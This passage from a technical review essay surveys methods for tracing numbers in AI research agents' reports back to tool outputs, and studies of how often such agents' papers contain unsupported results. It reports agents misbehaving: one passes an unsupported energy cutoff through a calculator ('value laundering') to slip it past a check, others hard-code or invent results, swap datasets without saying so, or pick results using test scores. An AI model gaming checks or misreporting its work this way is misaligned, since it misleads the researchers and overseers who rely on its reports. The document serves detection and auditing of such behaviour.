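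*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for simulating materials that must give a source for the numbers it reuses. When the agent passes an earlier result to a tool, it names the stored result, and the software checks that the value passed matches the stored one.

Matching a reported number to a tool output is not enough, because an agent can pass a number of its own choosing through a tool. In one run, an agent calculating how carbon monoxide binds to platinum had to choose an energy cutoff, a setting that affects the calculation's accuracy. Tests up to 80 rydbergs (a unit of energy) had not reached a stable result, so the selection tool did not recommend a value. The agent then tried to make 80 look like a result by sending it through the calculator with the formula x0, which returns its input unchanged. A language model that reviewed the calls rejected this one,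 so the agent tried x0 × 1.0. The reviewer rejected that too, calling it "value laundering". Either call would have produced a real tool output of 80. Further tests showed that the calculation needed a cutoff of 95 rydbergs.

### Report by reference

Even with a complete log, an agent can miscopy a number when it writes the report. Reporting by reference removes the copying step because the agent writes a pointer to a stored result, and software inserts the value when it builds the document.

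Suppose the butane agent works in a notebook, a document that combines text with blocks of code called cells. One cell calculates the energy difference and saves it under a name:

```python
gauche = load_result("run_1", "energy")
anti   = load_result("run_2", "energy")
save_result("butane_gap", (gauche - anti) * 627.5, unit="kcal/mol")
```

The agent then writes this sentence in its report:

```
Gauche butane lies {{butane_gap}} kcal/mol above the anti form.
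```

The build program finds the stored value, 0.616205, rounds it to two decimal places and prints 0.62. If the agent misspells the name, the build stops with an error. If the chemist repeats both calculations with a larger basis set, runs the cell again and gets 0.58, the next version of the report will contain 0.58.

With retyping, the agent reads 0.616205 in the tool output and writes "0.62" itself. It could write 0.26 by mistake, and the number in the text would stay the same even if a new calculation gave a different result. *PaperOrchestra* (2026), a system for writing research papers, relies on the model to retype numbers. Its instructions include "Do not hallucinate numbers" and require the model to take exact values from the experiment log.

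The idea of keeping text and code together comes from literate programming, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1984. A programmer writes one document that contains both a program and its explanation. Sweave, released in 2002 for the statistical language R, also ran the code in a document and inserted the results into the text, so a scientist could write a sentence with a piece of code in place of a number.

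*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar idea to language models. The model writes ordinary text with references to fields in a data table, so readers can see where each value came from.

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) introduces data-to-paper, a system that analyses a dataset and writes a paper about it. Its method falls between retyping and report by reference. The software labels every number in the results before passing them to the model. The model still types each number but must attach the matching label, and a program rejects any number with a missing or wrong label.

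For a value that needs further arithmetic, the model writes a formula and an explanation, and the software calculates the result. With the butane energies, the formula would be:

```
\num((-157.297430 + 157.298412) * 627.5, "Difference in kcal/mol")
```

Each energy in the formula also needs its label. A reader of the finished paper can click on a number to see its formula, then follow links to the table, the output file and the lines of code that produced it. If a value is missing, the model has to write "[unknown]" rather than invent a number, and the software then stops the whole run.

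Newer agents sometimes build their own system of references. *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of machine-written papers, includes part of a run in which an agent stored its paper's numbers in a file called `numbers.tex`. Each number was a macro, a named piece of text that the typesetting program LaTeX inserts wherever the name appears. After repeating the analysis, the agent wrote a script to compare a group of these macros with the new results. This is better than checking by eye, but the agent wrote the script itself and could have left out some values or compared them with the wrong results.

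None of this helps if the agent types a number directly instead of using a reference. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) addresses this problem by having the program that displays the text check each linked number against the data. The program uses a stated rule for rounding or tolerance and marks the number as verified if it matches. All other numbers remain unverified by default, so a reader can see which ones lack a checked source.

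### What can still go wrong

A pointer can lead to the wrong result. In the example with three folded shapes, the agent could insert B's energy into a sentence about C, and the report would build without an error. Penkov and Shen found a similar problem in their notebook, where one measurement had two analysis files attached. One file was labelled with a different sample's code, and nothing recorded which analysis the researchers had accepted. Storing the molecule, quantity and unit with each result would let software compare them with the sentence, but the software would first have to identify what the sentence is about.

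Notebooks add another risk because people and agents can run cells in any order. Suppose the first cell loads the MP2 energies, the second calculates the gap, and the third loads energies from a faster method under the same variable names. If the agent runs the first cell, then the third, then the second, it will save the faster method's gap as the MP2 gap. Anyone reading the notebook from top to bottom would think the value came from MP2. To prevent this, the build program can clear the notebook's memory and run every cell in order before it inserts any numbers.

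Many notebooks would fail at that step. Penkov and Shen cite a study of 10,388 biomedical notebooks for which the researchers could install the required software. Only 1,203 (12%) ran without errors. The failures include errors of every kind, so the study does not show how often cells had been run out of order.

A stored value can also become outdated when someone replaces a file or updates the program that reads it. Penkov and Shen redesigned their notebook to store each value with its source file and the version of the program that read it, or with its formula if the notebook calculated the value. The software can then reread the files and flag any value that has changed. It found no changes in two test studies that agents had recorded. Before the redesign, agents named the source files in their written notes but stored none of their results in the notebook's table of values, where software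 could have checked them.

Made-up inputs are harder to catch because every later link can be correct. The reference for shape C would lead to a real calculation, and readers would have to trace that calculation back to its file of invented coordinates to see that the agent wrote the file. The build program could reject results based on files the agent wrote, but it would also reject legitimate ones, such as those based on a structure the user asked the agent to draw.

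The words around a correct number can also be wrong. "Gauche butane is more stable by {{butane_gap}} kcal/mol" would print the correct value but reverse the conclusion. Software could choose "above" or "below" from the sign of the result, but the energy alone is not enough to check an explanation of the difference. A sentence such as "We repeated both calculations" contains no result to insert, so checkers still have to compare it with the log after the agent writes the report.

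### Do these methods reduce errors?

No published experiment appears to have compared how many wrong numbers otherwise identical scientific agents report with and without report by reference. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) claims that converting result files before the writing stage "significantly reduced numerical transcription errors", but gives no figure with the claim. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested their references with human readers and found that the references can make checking easier, which is a separate benefit from preventing errors.

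Ifargan and colleagues measured errors in papers that data-to-paper produced before they added the links between numbers and code, so their results do not show whether the links helped. When the system chose its own research questions, eight of ten papers had a correct analysis with only minor problems in wording. When it tried to reproduce a more complex published study, 90% of its attempts failed. The links would probably not have prevented the two serious errors in the first ten papers, because one paper misinterpreted a correct analysis and the other used a faulty analysis.

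Wang and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, running their materials agent on the platinum problem with and without its checks, at least three times each. Without the checks, the agent attempted all 26 essential steps but carried out only 81% of them correctly. With the checks, it completed all 26. Part of this improvement follows from the design, because the agent could not continue until a step had passed.

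The final answers were almost equally accurate, with errors of 0.2% without the checks and 0.1% with them. In the unchecked runs, some tests of the simulation settings never reached a stable result, and the agent chose settings that seemed reasonable. The resulting errors partly cancelled, so comparing only the final answers would have hidden the problem. The full checks used about 13 times as many input tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest skipping them for quick exploration and using them for results that will support a scientific claim.

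## Can a finished report be checked against the tool outputs?

Most agents write their reports without receipts or stored references, so anyone checking a number has only the finished text and the files left from the run. A program can search those files for the number, or a coding agent can read and rerun the code that should have produced it.

### Searching the files for a number

The simplest test checks whether a reported number appears anywhere in the run's result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this on 211 results from machine-written papers they had labelled by hand. The test accepted all 158 traceable numbers, but also 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. When they measured it separately on two samples, it accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers.

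Most of the unsupported numbers were real results reported for the wrong experiment, so they do occur in the files. Result files are also often so large that a short number will occur somewhere by chance. Suppose a run leaves 5,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. That range contains about 1,000 numbers with three decimal places, so an invented one has a probability of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, of matching at least one stored value. With four decimal places, the probability is still about 39%.

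### How the claim-to-evidence checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. It uses no language model, so it gives the same result every time.

The program first reads the paper's LaTeX source, replaces macros with their values and collects every number that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with a single significant digit. For each remaining number, it records the surrounding 160 characters as context, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table.

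The program then collects every number in the run's data files, logs and plain-text output, and labels each one. In a JSON file (a common format for structured data), the label is the chain of field names leading to the value. In a table, it is the column header and the first fields of the row, and in a log, it is the whole line. The program ignores code, the paper itself and the agent's notes, because a number can appear there without an experiment having produced it. It also skips bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, because papers seldom quote a single raw value.

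A reported value v with d decimal places matches a stored value u if u rounds to v:

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages the program also tries 100u, so 8.04% matches a stored 0.0804.

Next, the program scores how well each match fits the context. If C is the set of content words in the number's context, and E is the set in the stored value's label and file path, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

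Here |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words in the two sets combined. The reported number gets the score of its best match, S.

If the program counts every word except "the", the sentence "Gauche butane lies 0.62 kcal/mol above the anti form" has eight words. A result file contains 0.616205 with the label `butane_gauche_gap_kcal`, which has four words, three of them in the sentence. Leaving aside the file path, the two sets contain nine different words, so the score is 3 / (√9 × √8) = 0.35. A timer line of 0.62 seconds would also match the value, but it shares no words with the sentence and scores 0.

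A good score can still be an accident if a file holds many similar values with similar labels. The program therefore repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are copies of the claim with the value moved up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place. For 0.62, the decoys range from 0.52 to 0.72. The program then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys scoring at least S) / (1 + number of decoys)

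A number that outscores all ten decoys gets p = 1/11, or 0.09. If one decoy ties it, p rises to 2/11, or 0.18.

There are three possible verdicts:

- A number is certified if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1.
- It is untraced if no stored value matches it, leaving aside bulk data.
- It is unattributed if a value matches but fails either of the two tests.

The program would certify the butane figure. But suppose the chemist had also run the calculation with a larger basis set, and the files listed that result, 0.58, under the same label. Because 0.58 is one of the decoys, it would tie with the true value, and the program would leave the correct figure unattributed.

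Alfaqeeh and colleagues give two examples from the agents' papers. In the first, a paper gives the entropy of half of a chain of particles as 0.8749 bits. Two stored values match, and the better match is 0.87487, labelled `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the program certifies the number. The second example is the encoder result of 0.1000, a value that occurs 24 times in the agent's files. The best match, a configuration setting, scores only 0.11, so the program leaves the number unattributed. The human annotators agreed with the program, labelling the first number "traceable" and the second "wrong source".

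### How accurate is it?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the two thresholds before anyone labelled a number, so the labels are a fair test. The annotators judged 78 of the 85 certified numbers traceable, which is 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%).

The program fails to certify many traceable numbers. It certified 78 of the 158 in the sample, and that share falls to about a third after correcting for how the researchers chose the sample.

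The word score provides most of the protection against misattribution. Used alone, it accepted 95 traceable numbers and 8 unsupported ones. Adding the decoy test excluded 17 of those traceable numbers but only one of the unsupported ones. The decoy test is more useful against invented values. The word score alone would have certified 18.9% of the numbers the researchers deliberately shifted, compared with 1.3% for both tests together.

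The team also tried scoring by similarity of meaning instead of shared words. This version certified 21 numbers in the test set, compared with 57 for the original at the same precision on the tuning data. Field names such as `rel_l2_std` probably explain the difference, because only the exact word "std" separates a standard deviation from a mean.

A language model's mistakes differ from the checker's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' written rules, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching stored values for each number. The model recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones, whereas the checker accepted only 7 of all 53 unsupported numbers.

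Using both is more reliable than using either alone. The published counts for the 129 results that played no part in tuning imply this breakdown:

| Checker | Language model | Numbers | Of these, traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | Accepted | 52 | 51 |
| Not certified | Accepted | 50 | 40 |
| Certified | Rejected | 5 | 0 |
| Not certified | Rejected | 22 | 3 |

A number that passes both checks is therefore very likely to have a proper source, and one that fails both probably does not. The last two rows are based on few cases, and certified numbers are more common in this sample than in a typical paper. The two checks are not independent, because the model receives only the stored values that the checker's search finds.

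### What does a failed check mean?

The checker misses about two-thirds of the traceable numbers, so a failed check is weak evidence that a number is wrong. For example, if 70 of a paper's 100 numbers are traceable, a recall of 0.34 means the checker certifies about 24 of them. A precision of 0.95 means it also certifies about one unsupported number. Of the roughly 75 numbers that fail the check, about 46 are traceable and 29 are unsupported.

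A reader who treated all 75 numbers that failed the check as false would be wrong about most of them. A number has a 30% chance of being unsupported before the check and about a 39% chance after failing it. Most uncertified numbers were also traceable in the labelled samples, an estimated 57% in one and 72% in the other.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 18 cases, a different stored value, often from a log line, scored higher. In 13, the score fell just below the threshold, typically because the sentence reported several numbers and so contained many words that no single label shared. In the other six, nearby values fitted equally well, as 0.58 did in the butane example.

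The checker would also call the butane figure untraced if the agent had done the subtraction in its own text.

These misses also complicate comparisons between agents. The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how traceable the numbers are, because the checker found about half of the labelled traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents.

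That explanation is doubtful. If 63% of Sol's numbers passed and 92% of those were traceable, the checker must have found at least 58% of Sol's traceable numbers. For Astra, the same calculation gives at least 70%, about twice the overall average. The rates in the labelled sample may be equal because the sampling drew roughly fixed proportions of certified and uncertified numbers. Some of the gap between agents probably comes from differences in how clearly their result files are labelled.

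A low certified share is not evidence of misconduct. For example, the checker certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, although 99% of them appeared somewhere in its files and the benchmark's judge rated its integrity highly. The researchers read 14 of the uncertified claims and found some traceable values in sentences full of numbers and some values that the agent had calculated while writing.

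### Having an agent rerun the code

A result file cannot show whether the experiment behind it matched the paper's description. FabScore, the system built by Chen and colleagues, looks for such mismatches in the code. A coding agent works through each paper in four stages:

1. It lists the numbers in the tables and results section, and the figures, as separate claims.
2. It reads the paper, code and saved outputs, and settles the claims that this evidence can decide.
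3. For each remaining claim, a new session of the agent runs the smallest useful command. If a needed file is missing, the agent first tries to recreate it with the paper's own code.
4. Each claim receives one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 6,978 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, saved outputs or a rerun support the claim | 50.0% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper | 1.4% |
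| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The code produces a different value | 3.0% |
| No code files | The agent finds no relevant code | 28.8%, together with the next row |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant material exists but does not settle the claim | |

The agent can't verify a figure from its image file alone, because the image might have come from an earlier experiment. It needs the plotted data or a script that regenerates the figure.

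One conference submission reported a success rate of 85.5% for a method, defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal. The evaluation script set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise instead of counting successful attempts. Rerunning the script would have produced a similar figure, so only someone who read the code could have found the problem. Another paper reported a change of about 10 percentage points, but the results file recorded 2.2. The agent could find this mismatch without running anything.

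To measure false alarms, Chen and colleagues had two experts review each fabrication that FabScore reported in 30 papers. With Claude Code as the coding agent, the experts confirmed 142 of 144 detections, a precision of 98.6%. With OpenAI's Codex, they confirmed 270 of 337 (80.1%). Codex's most common mistake was to call a claim fabricated when there was too little evidence to decide. Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because it raised fewer false alarms.

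The 98.6% may be somewhat too high, because the experts could see FabScore's verdict and explanation as they worked. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, labelled numbers without seeing the checker's verdicts. Precision also doesn't count the fabrications that an agent misses, and Chen and colleagues did not measure those. The Codex results suggest that Claude Code found at most about half (142 of 270) of the fabrications in these papers, unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently.

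### What FabScore's rates mean

Altogether, FabScore labelled 1,479 claims as fabricated, or 21.2%. The share of papers with at least one such claim varied widely between sources:

| Source | Papers | Claims | Papers with a fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 2,438 | 59.3% |
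| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 1,387 | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 10.0% |

The overall rate depends heavily on this mix. The Agents4Science submissions supplied 55% of the claims and 69% of the fabrications. FARS, the newest of the automated research systems in the study, had a rate of 0.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that its more advanced models and use of several cooperating agents may explain the low rate.

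MLR-Agent had the highest fabrication rate, at 53.6% of claims, but half of its papers contained no detected fabrication. The fabricated claims were concentrated in the other half, so most of the results in those papers must have been unsound.

The broad definition of fabrication also raises the rate. Of the 1,174 experiment fabrications, 44.6% replaced part of the experiment with hard-coded or simulated values. These make up about 7.5% of all claims and are closest to what most people would call fabrication. Another 24.0% came from wrong formulas or metrics, 18.8% from steps that the code skipped or carried out differently, and 3.5% from software bugs. In a paper by human authors, a reader would probably assume that most of these last three kinds were mistakes.

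### The cost of rerunning

Chen and colleagues ran FabScore on a server with one H200 graphics processor but do not report the cost or running time per paper. The cost grows with the number of claims that need execution, because each gets its own agent session. FabScore counts experiments that take too long to repeat as unverifiable.

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) limited a similar system to 10 million tokens and 60 minutes per paper, including the time spent running code. Within that budget, the system can retrain models only for a paper's central claims. If a program crashes, the agent has up to three rounds to repair file paths, software dependencies or launch settings, but it may not change the experiment. A completed run counts as evidence only if its dataset, metric and model match those in the claim. The system treats a different result as inconsistent only if the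 gap clearly exceeds the variation the paper reports, which avoids false alarms from ordinary randomness.

Across 300 papers by people and AI systems, it labelled 6.8% of the flawed or questionable claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex with the same instructions and budget. The evaluation also covered claims about theory and earlier literature, so the difference does not measure what rerunning adds.

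The file checker makes no model calls, so repeating it costs almost nothing, but it may not finish on large runs. It finished 102 of the 135 papers in the benchmark. Of the rest, 15 exceeded a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes, 16 had too many files to store, and the program failed on two.

### Which method catches which problem?

| Problem in the report | Matching numbers to result files | Reading and rerunning the code |
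|---|---|---|
| Never-run action | Usually missed, as many such claims contain no number or only a whole number | Caught if the code contradicts the claim, otherwise unverifiable |
| Invented value | Rarely certified, but the checker cannot tell that it is invented | Caught if the code or its output contradicts it |
| Altered number | Rarely certified | Caught if a saved file or a rerun gives the right value |
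| Misattributed number | Usually not certified | Caught if the agent finds the value for the right run |
| Misread unit | Often missed, because the value itself matches | Caught if the agent compares the units |
| Made-up input data | Missed | Caught if the code shows where the data came from |
| Unsupported interpretation | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

The file checker identifies evidence by file type, so it would probably accept numbers from a `results.csv` that the agent had typed itself. A coding agent could detect this by looking for the script that should have written the file.

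Much of what FabScore found could be detected without rerunning the code. Of the 206 result fabrications, 85.9% conflicted with saved logs or files, and the agent found 10.2% only by running the code. Chen and colleagues don't report this breakdown for the other two types, but an agent can often find a wrong dataset or a hard-coded value by reading the code.

The code must be rerun when the files do not contain the result. *ScientistOne* (2026), a paper on an automated research system, includes an audit that does this. One machine-written paper reported a headline score of 12.74, but its submitted code produced 26.24. This mismatch doesn't prove that the agent invented 12.74, since the score could have come from an earlier version of the program. In another paper, the agent had renamed a cost metric "utility" and reversed its direction, so a result worse than the baseline looked like an improvement.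 A search for the value alone could miss this error, because it was in what the number meant.

A sensible order is to match the report's numbers against the files first, give any unconfirmed numbers to a language model, and then rerun code for the important results that remain in doubt. Rerunning code can't check every result, because a script cannot repeat a measurement on a physical sample and a live database may return different records a month later. Checking whether the agent actually searched the literature or repeated a measurement requires the execution log.

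### Checking an interpretation

Neither method checks whether the report interprets the numbers correctly. The file checker reads only numbers, and FabScore instructs its agent to skip statements without a number, such as "significant improvement". In the folded-molecule example, both methods could confirm the energy of shape A but would not examine the claim that a hydrogen bond stabilises that shape.

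Rerunning the code would not have shown that the forecasting agent's 22.4% improvement was misleading either, because the figure was correct. A checker would have had to ask whether the comparison was fair.

FactReview goes further than the other two systems by having an agent look for an experiment behind each experimental conclusion and judge whether the comparisons are fair. These judgments about study design come from a language model, and Yue and colleagues don't report a separate accuracy for them in their main results.

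To check the hydrogen-bond claim, a chemist would first decide what evidence could support or rule out the explanation, such as the distance between the relevant atoms in shape A or the energy of a similar molecule that cannot form the bond. The chemist would then search the log to see whether the agent had calculated either one.

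## Do reviewers catch unsupported results?

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) point out in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that journal and conference reviewers mainly judge the manuscript and only occasionally the code. Submissions do not normally include an agent's execution log.

A reviewer with only the manuscript can compare its numbers with one another, with published values and with what is possible. Suppose the paper on the folded molecules gives shape A an energy of −7.24 kcal/mol when the tool returned −7.42. Both values are plausible and have the same number of decimals. If the agent also used the wrong value to calculate the energy gap between A and B, the paper would give 1.14 instead of 1.32, and its text and tables would agree.

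Impossible values are easier to notice. For example, an accuracy of 83.1% on 40 test images must be wrong, because each image counts for 2.5 percentage points. But such cases are rare. Of the 206 claims that FabScore labelled as result fabrications, Chen and colleagues attributed only about six (2.9%) to a mathematically impossible value.

### How an automated reviewer works

An automated reviewer is a language model that receives a paper, reviewing guidelines and a rating scale, and writes a peer-review report with comments and a score. The Agents4Science conference used three automated reviewers, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. All three had the same instructions and rated each paper from 1 to 6 using the NeurIPS conference's reviewing guidelines (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*).

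The organisers tuned the models' instructions on older conference papers to bring the models' scores closer to the average human score. This steers the models toward agreeing with human reviewers, who had also worked mainly from the papers. It does not test whether the models can find false results, because nobody had established which of those papers contained any.

The three reviewers' average scores were 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A human expert also scored the 79 papers with the highest automated scores. On those papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73.

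Some of the reviews identified real discrepancies, such as an R² of 0.0148 in a paper's text but 0.005 in its table. Others were flattering. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the positive results.

### What the automated reviewers missed

Chen and colleagues compared these reviews with the output of FabScore, which checks a paper's claims by reading and running the paper's code. FabScore had labelled 1,027 claims as fabricated in 38 of the 54 Agents4Science submissions it examined. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided whether the automated reviews had raised a concern about each of these claims. The reviews had raised concerns about 142 of them and missed the other 86%.

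| Type of fabrication | Claims detected by FabScore | Claims questioned in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Data (code uses different data) | 27 | 14 (51.9%) |
| Experiment (code follows a different procedure) | 883 | 90 (10.2%) |
| Result (code produces a different value) | 117 | 38 (32.5%) |
| All | 1,027 | 142 (13.8%) |

The low figure for experiment fabrication makes sense, because the paper under review describes a sound procedure and only the code departs from it. Bianchi and colleagues do not mention reviewers running code. Of the 49 reviews that questioned a fabricated claim, 31 (63.3%) did so because they found contradictions in the paper, and two (4.1%) because the code did not match the text.

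The definition of a catch was lenient because a review only had to raise a concern about the claim, not call it false. But the count could also give reviewers too little credit. A single script with typed-in scores can produce dozens of fabricated claims, and a reviewer who objected to the experiment once might be credited with catching only a few of them.

The reviewers' results look better when counted by paper. Each paper had three reviews, so the 49 reviews that questioned a fabricated claim must have covered at least 17 of the 38 papers with fabrications (45%). But Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the reviewers raised similar concerns about sound claims, so it is unclear whether they could tell fabricated claims from sound ones.

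### Planted problems in two research agents

Luo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did measure false alarms. They first studied how Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that write whole papers, went wrong. The systems had to develop a method for sorting sequences of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. The researchers invented the task, so the systems could not have learned the answers in training.

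To find out whether the systems trained on the test data, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 30% of the labels wrong, a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score 70%, so a much higher score would need another explanation. In 20 runs, AI Scientist v2 reported four scores between 97% and 100%.

The code showed that neither system had trained on the test data. Instead, AI Scientist v2 had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own dataset in five runs, including those four. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs. Neither of those two papers disclosed it, and AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left it out too. (In a short talk on the study, Kasirzadeh, in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, answers yes when she asks whether the systems looked at test data during training, but the paper reports that they did not.)

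In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested how the systems choose which result to report. They took five candidate studies from each of 20 projects. The candidate that did best on the training and validation data (the data used during development) also did best on the test data. They then reversed only the test scores and let each system choose again. A system that ignored the test scores, as good practice requires, would have made the same choices.

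| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in development | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in development | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore let test scores influence what they reported, which makes a method look better than it is. A reader of the paper would see one good score and no mention of the other four candidates.

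In the two remaining experiments, the systems made poor choices but showed little sign of trying to make their results look good. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four of 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82.4% of runs. AI Scientist v2 favoured the easiest datasets, but only when the instructions listed the best previous scores. Given two equally valid measures of accuracy, neither system consistently reported the more flattering one.

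Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these four kinds of problem. For each kind, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the problem. When the systems had produced too few cases, the researchers created more by editing the code and logs.

| What the model received | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
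| Paper alone | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance, even though its instructions named the problem and explained how to look for it. Ordinary reviewers don't get such instructions. Logs and code made a large difference, but the test added both at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed overall.

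Even with the logs and code, false alarms would be a burden. If 100 of 1,000 submissions had a given problem, the model would flag 78 of them and 270 of the others, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. Editors could use such a model to choose papers for a closer look, but not to reject them.

Shah has described the systems' behaviour more strongly in public than the paper does. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, relaying a report in *Science*, quotes him saying both "engaged in acts that aren't acceptable in research". The paper calls the problems "pitfalls" and reports finding no evidence of deliberate misuse of metrics.

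The developers did not dispute the results. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told *Science* that the core findings were "worth taking seriously" and that such systems already come with disclaimers that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, who co-developed AI Scientist v2, said that his team does not advocate publishing the output as it is. These replies leave the checking to the user. But a user who reads only the finished paper has no more evidence than a reviewer, and either would have to open the logs and code to find an undisclosed dataset.

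### What changed when agents ran the code

In late 2026, a much larger experiment let agents review one another's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the preprint on this experiment by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall, Markus Buehler and others. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments used small open-weight language models, so other agents could repeat them.

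The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. Agents that audited headline findings recalculated them from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. Before the papers came out, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims, making 32 corrections in total. There was no comparison group without a ledger, so we can't tell whether the ledger caused the corrections.

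A number can match its output file and still come from a flawed experiment. In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as authors, editors and referees. Its referees read only the text, and 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or about four cents each. When the referees had to stop because their credits ran out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it found a serious problem in each one:

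- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

In the third case, the output file would have contained the correct answers, so comparing the paper with that file would not have revealed a problem. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

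The text-only referees could hardly tell flawed drafts from corrected ones. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Luo and colleagues' detector had the same difficulty when it received only the paper. In both tests, it would have been misleading to report how often a reviewer flagged flawed work without also reporting how often it flagged sound work.

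Running code also helped to sort important criticisms from unimportant ones, which the referees' labels often failed to do. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%).

The project also had two Gemini models compare 202 of the agents' papers with similar human preprints, using only the text. They rated the agents' papers about two points higher on a ten-point scale, both for rigour and for how well the claims fitted the evidence. However, all 21 text-only judge setups the project tested failed a basic check using text with scrambled words, so these ratings are weak evidence that the agents' claims were better supported.

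The agents were less reliable when they interpreted their results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, the agents treated the lack of significance as proof that no effect existed. Rerunning the code would reproduce the non-significant result, so a reviewer has to catch this error by reading the abstract and understanding the statistics.

### Human reviewers

Agents4Science also provides some of the best evidence about human reviewers. A human expert assessed each of the 79 papers that reached the second stage, without seeing the automated reviews, and the committee then accepted 48. Chen and colleagues examined the 27 accepted papers that had code and found at least one fabricated claim in 16. Human review did not keep these 16 papers out, but the committee may have accepted some of them despite an expert's doubts. Chen and colleagues did not analyse what the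 experts wrote.

Of the 27 rejected papers examined, 22 had a fabricated claim. If reviewers' decisions were unrelated to fabrication, a gap at least as large as 16 against 22 would still occur by chance about 13% of the time. Fabrication may have been more common in the rejected papers, but the sample is too small to be sure.

Other machine-written papers have passed human review. A paper by the AI Scientist passed the first round at an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that double-blind reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from Autoscience Institute, though people had contributed to them to varying degrees. These acceptances are little evidence that the numbers were right, because neither review process is reported to have compared the papers with their logs.

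Reviewers with unusually close knowledge of the subject have been stricter. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to review the agents' papers. These reviewers rejected both. Unlike most reviewers, they had spent months on the same questions, and they may have been harsher because they knew an AI system had written the papers. The agents' own automated reviews had already raised many of the same issues, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

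None of these cases measures how often a human reviewer notices a false number. To find out, researchers could insert known errors into some papers, leave others unchanged, and compare how often reviewers question each group.

### What reviewers could receive

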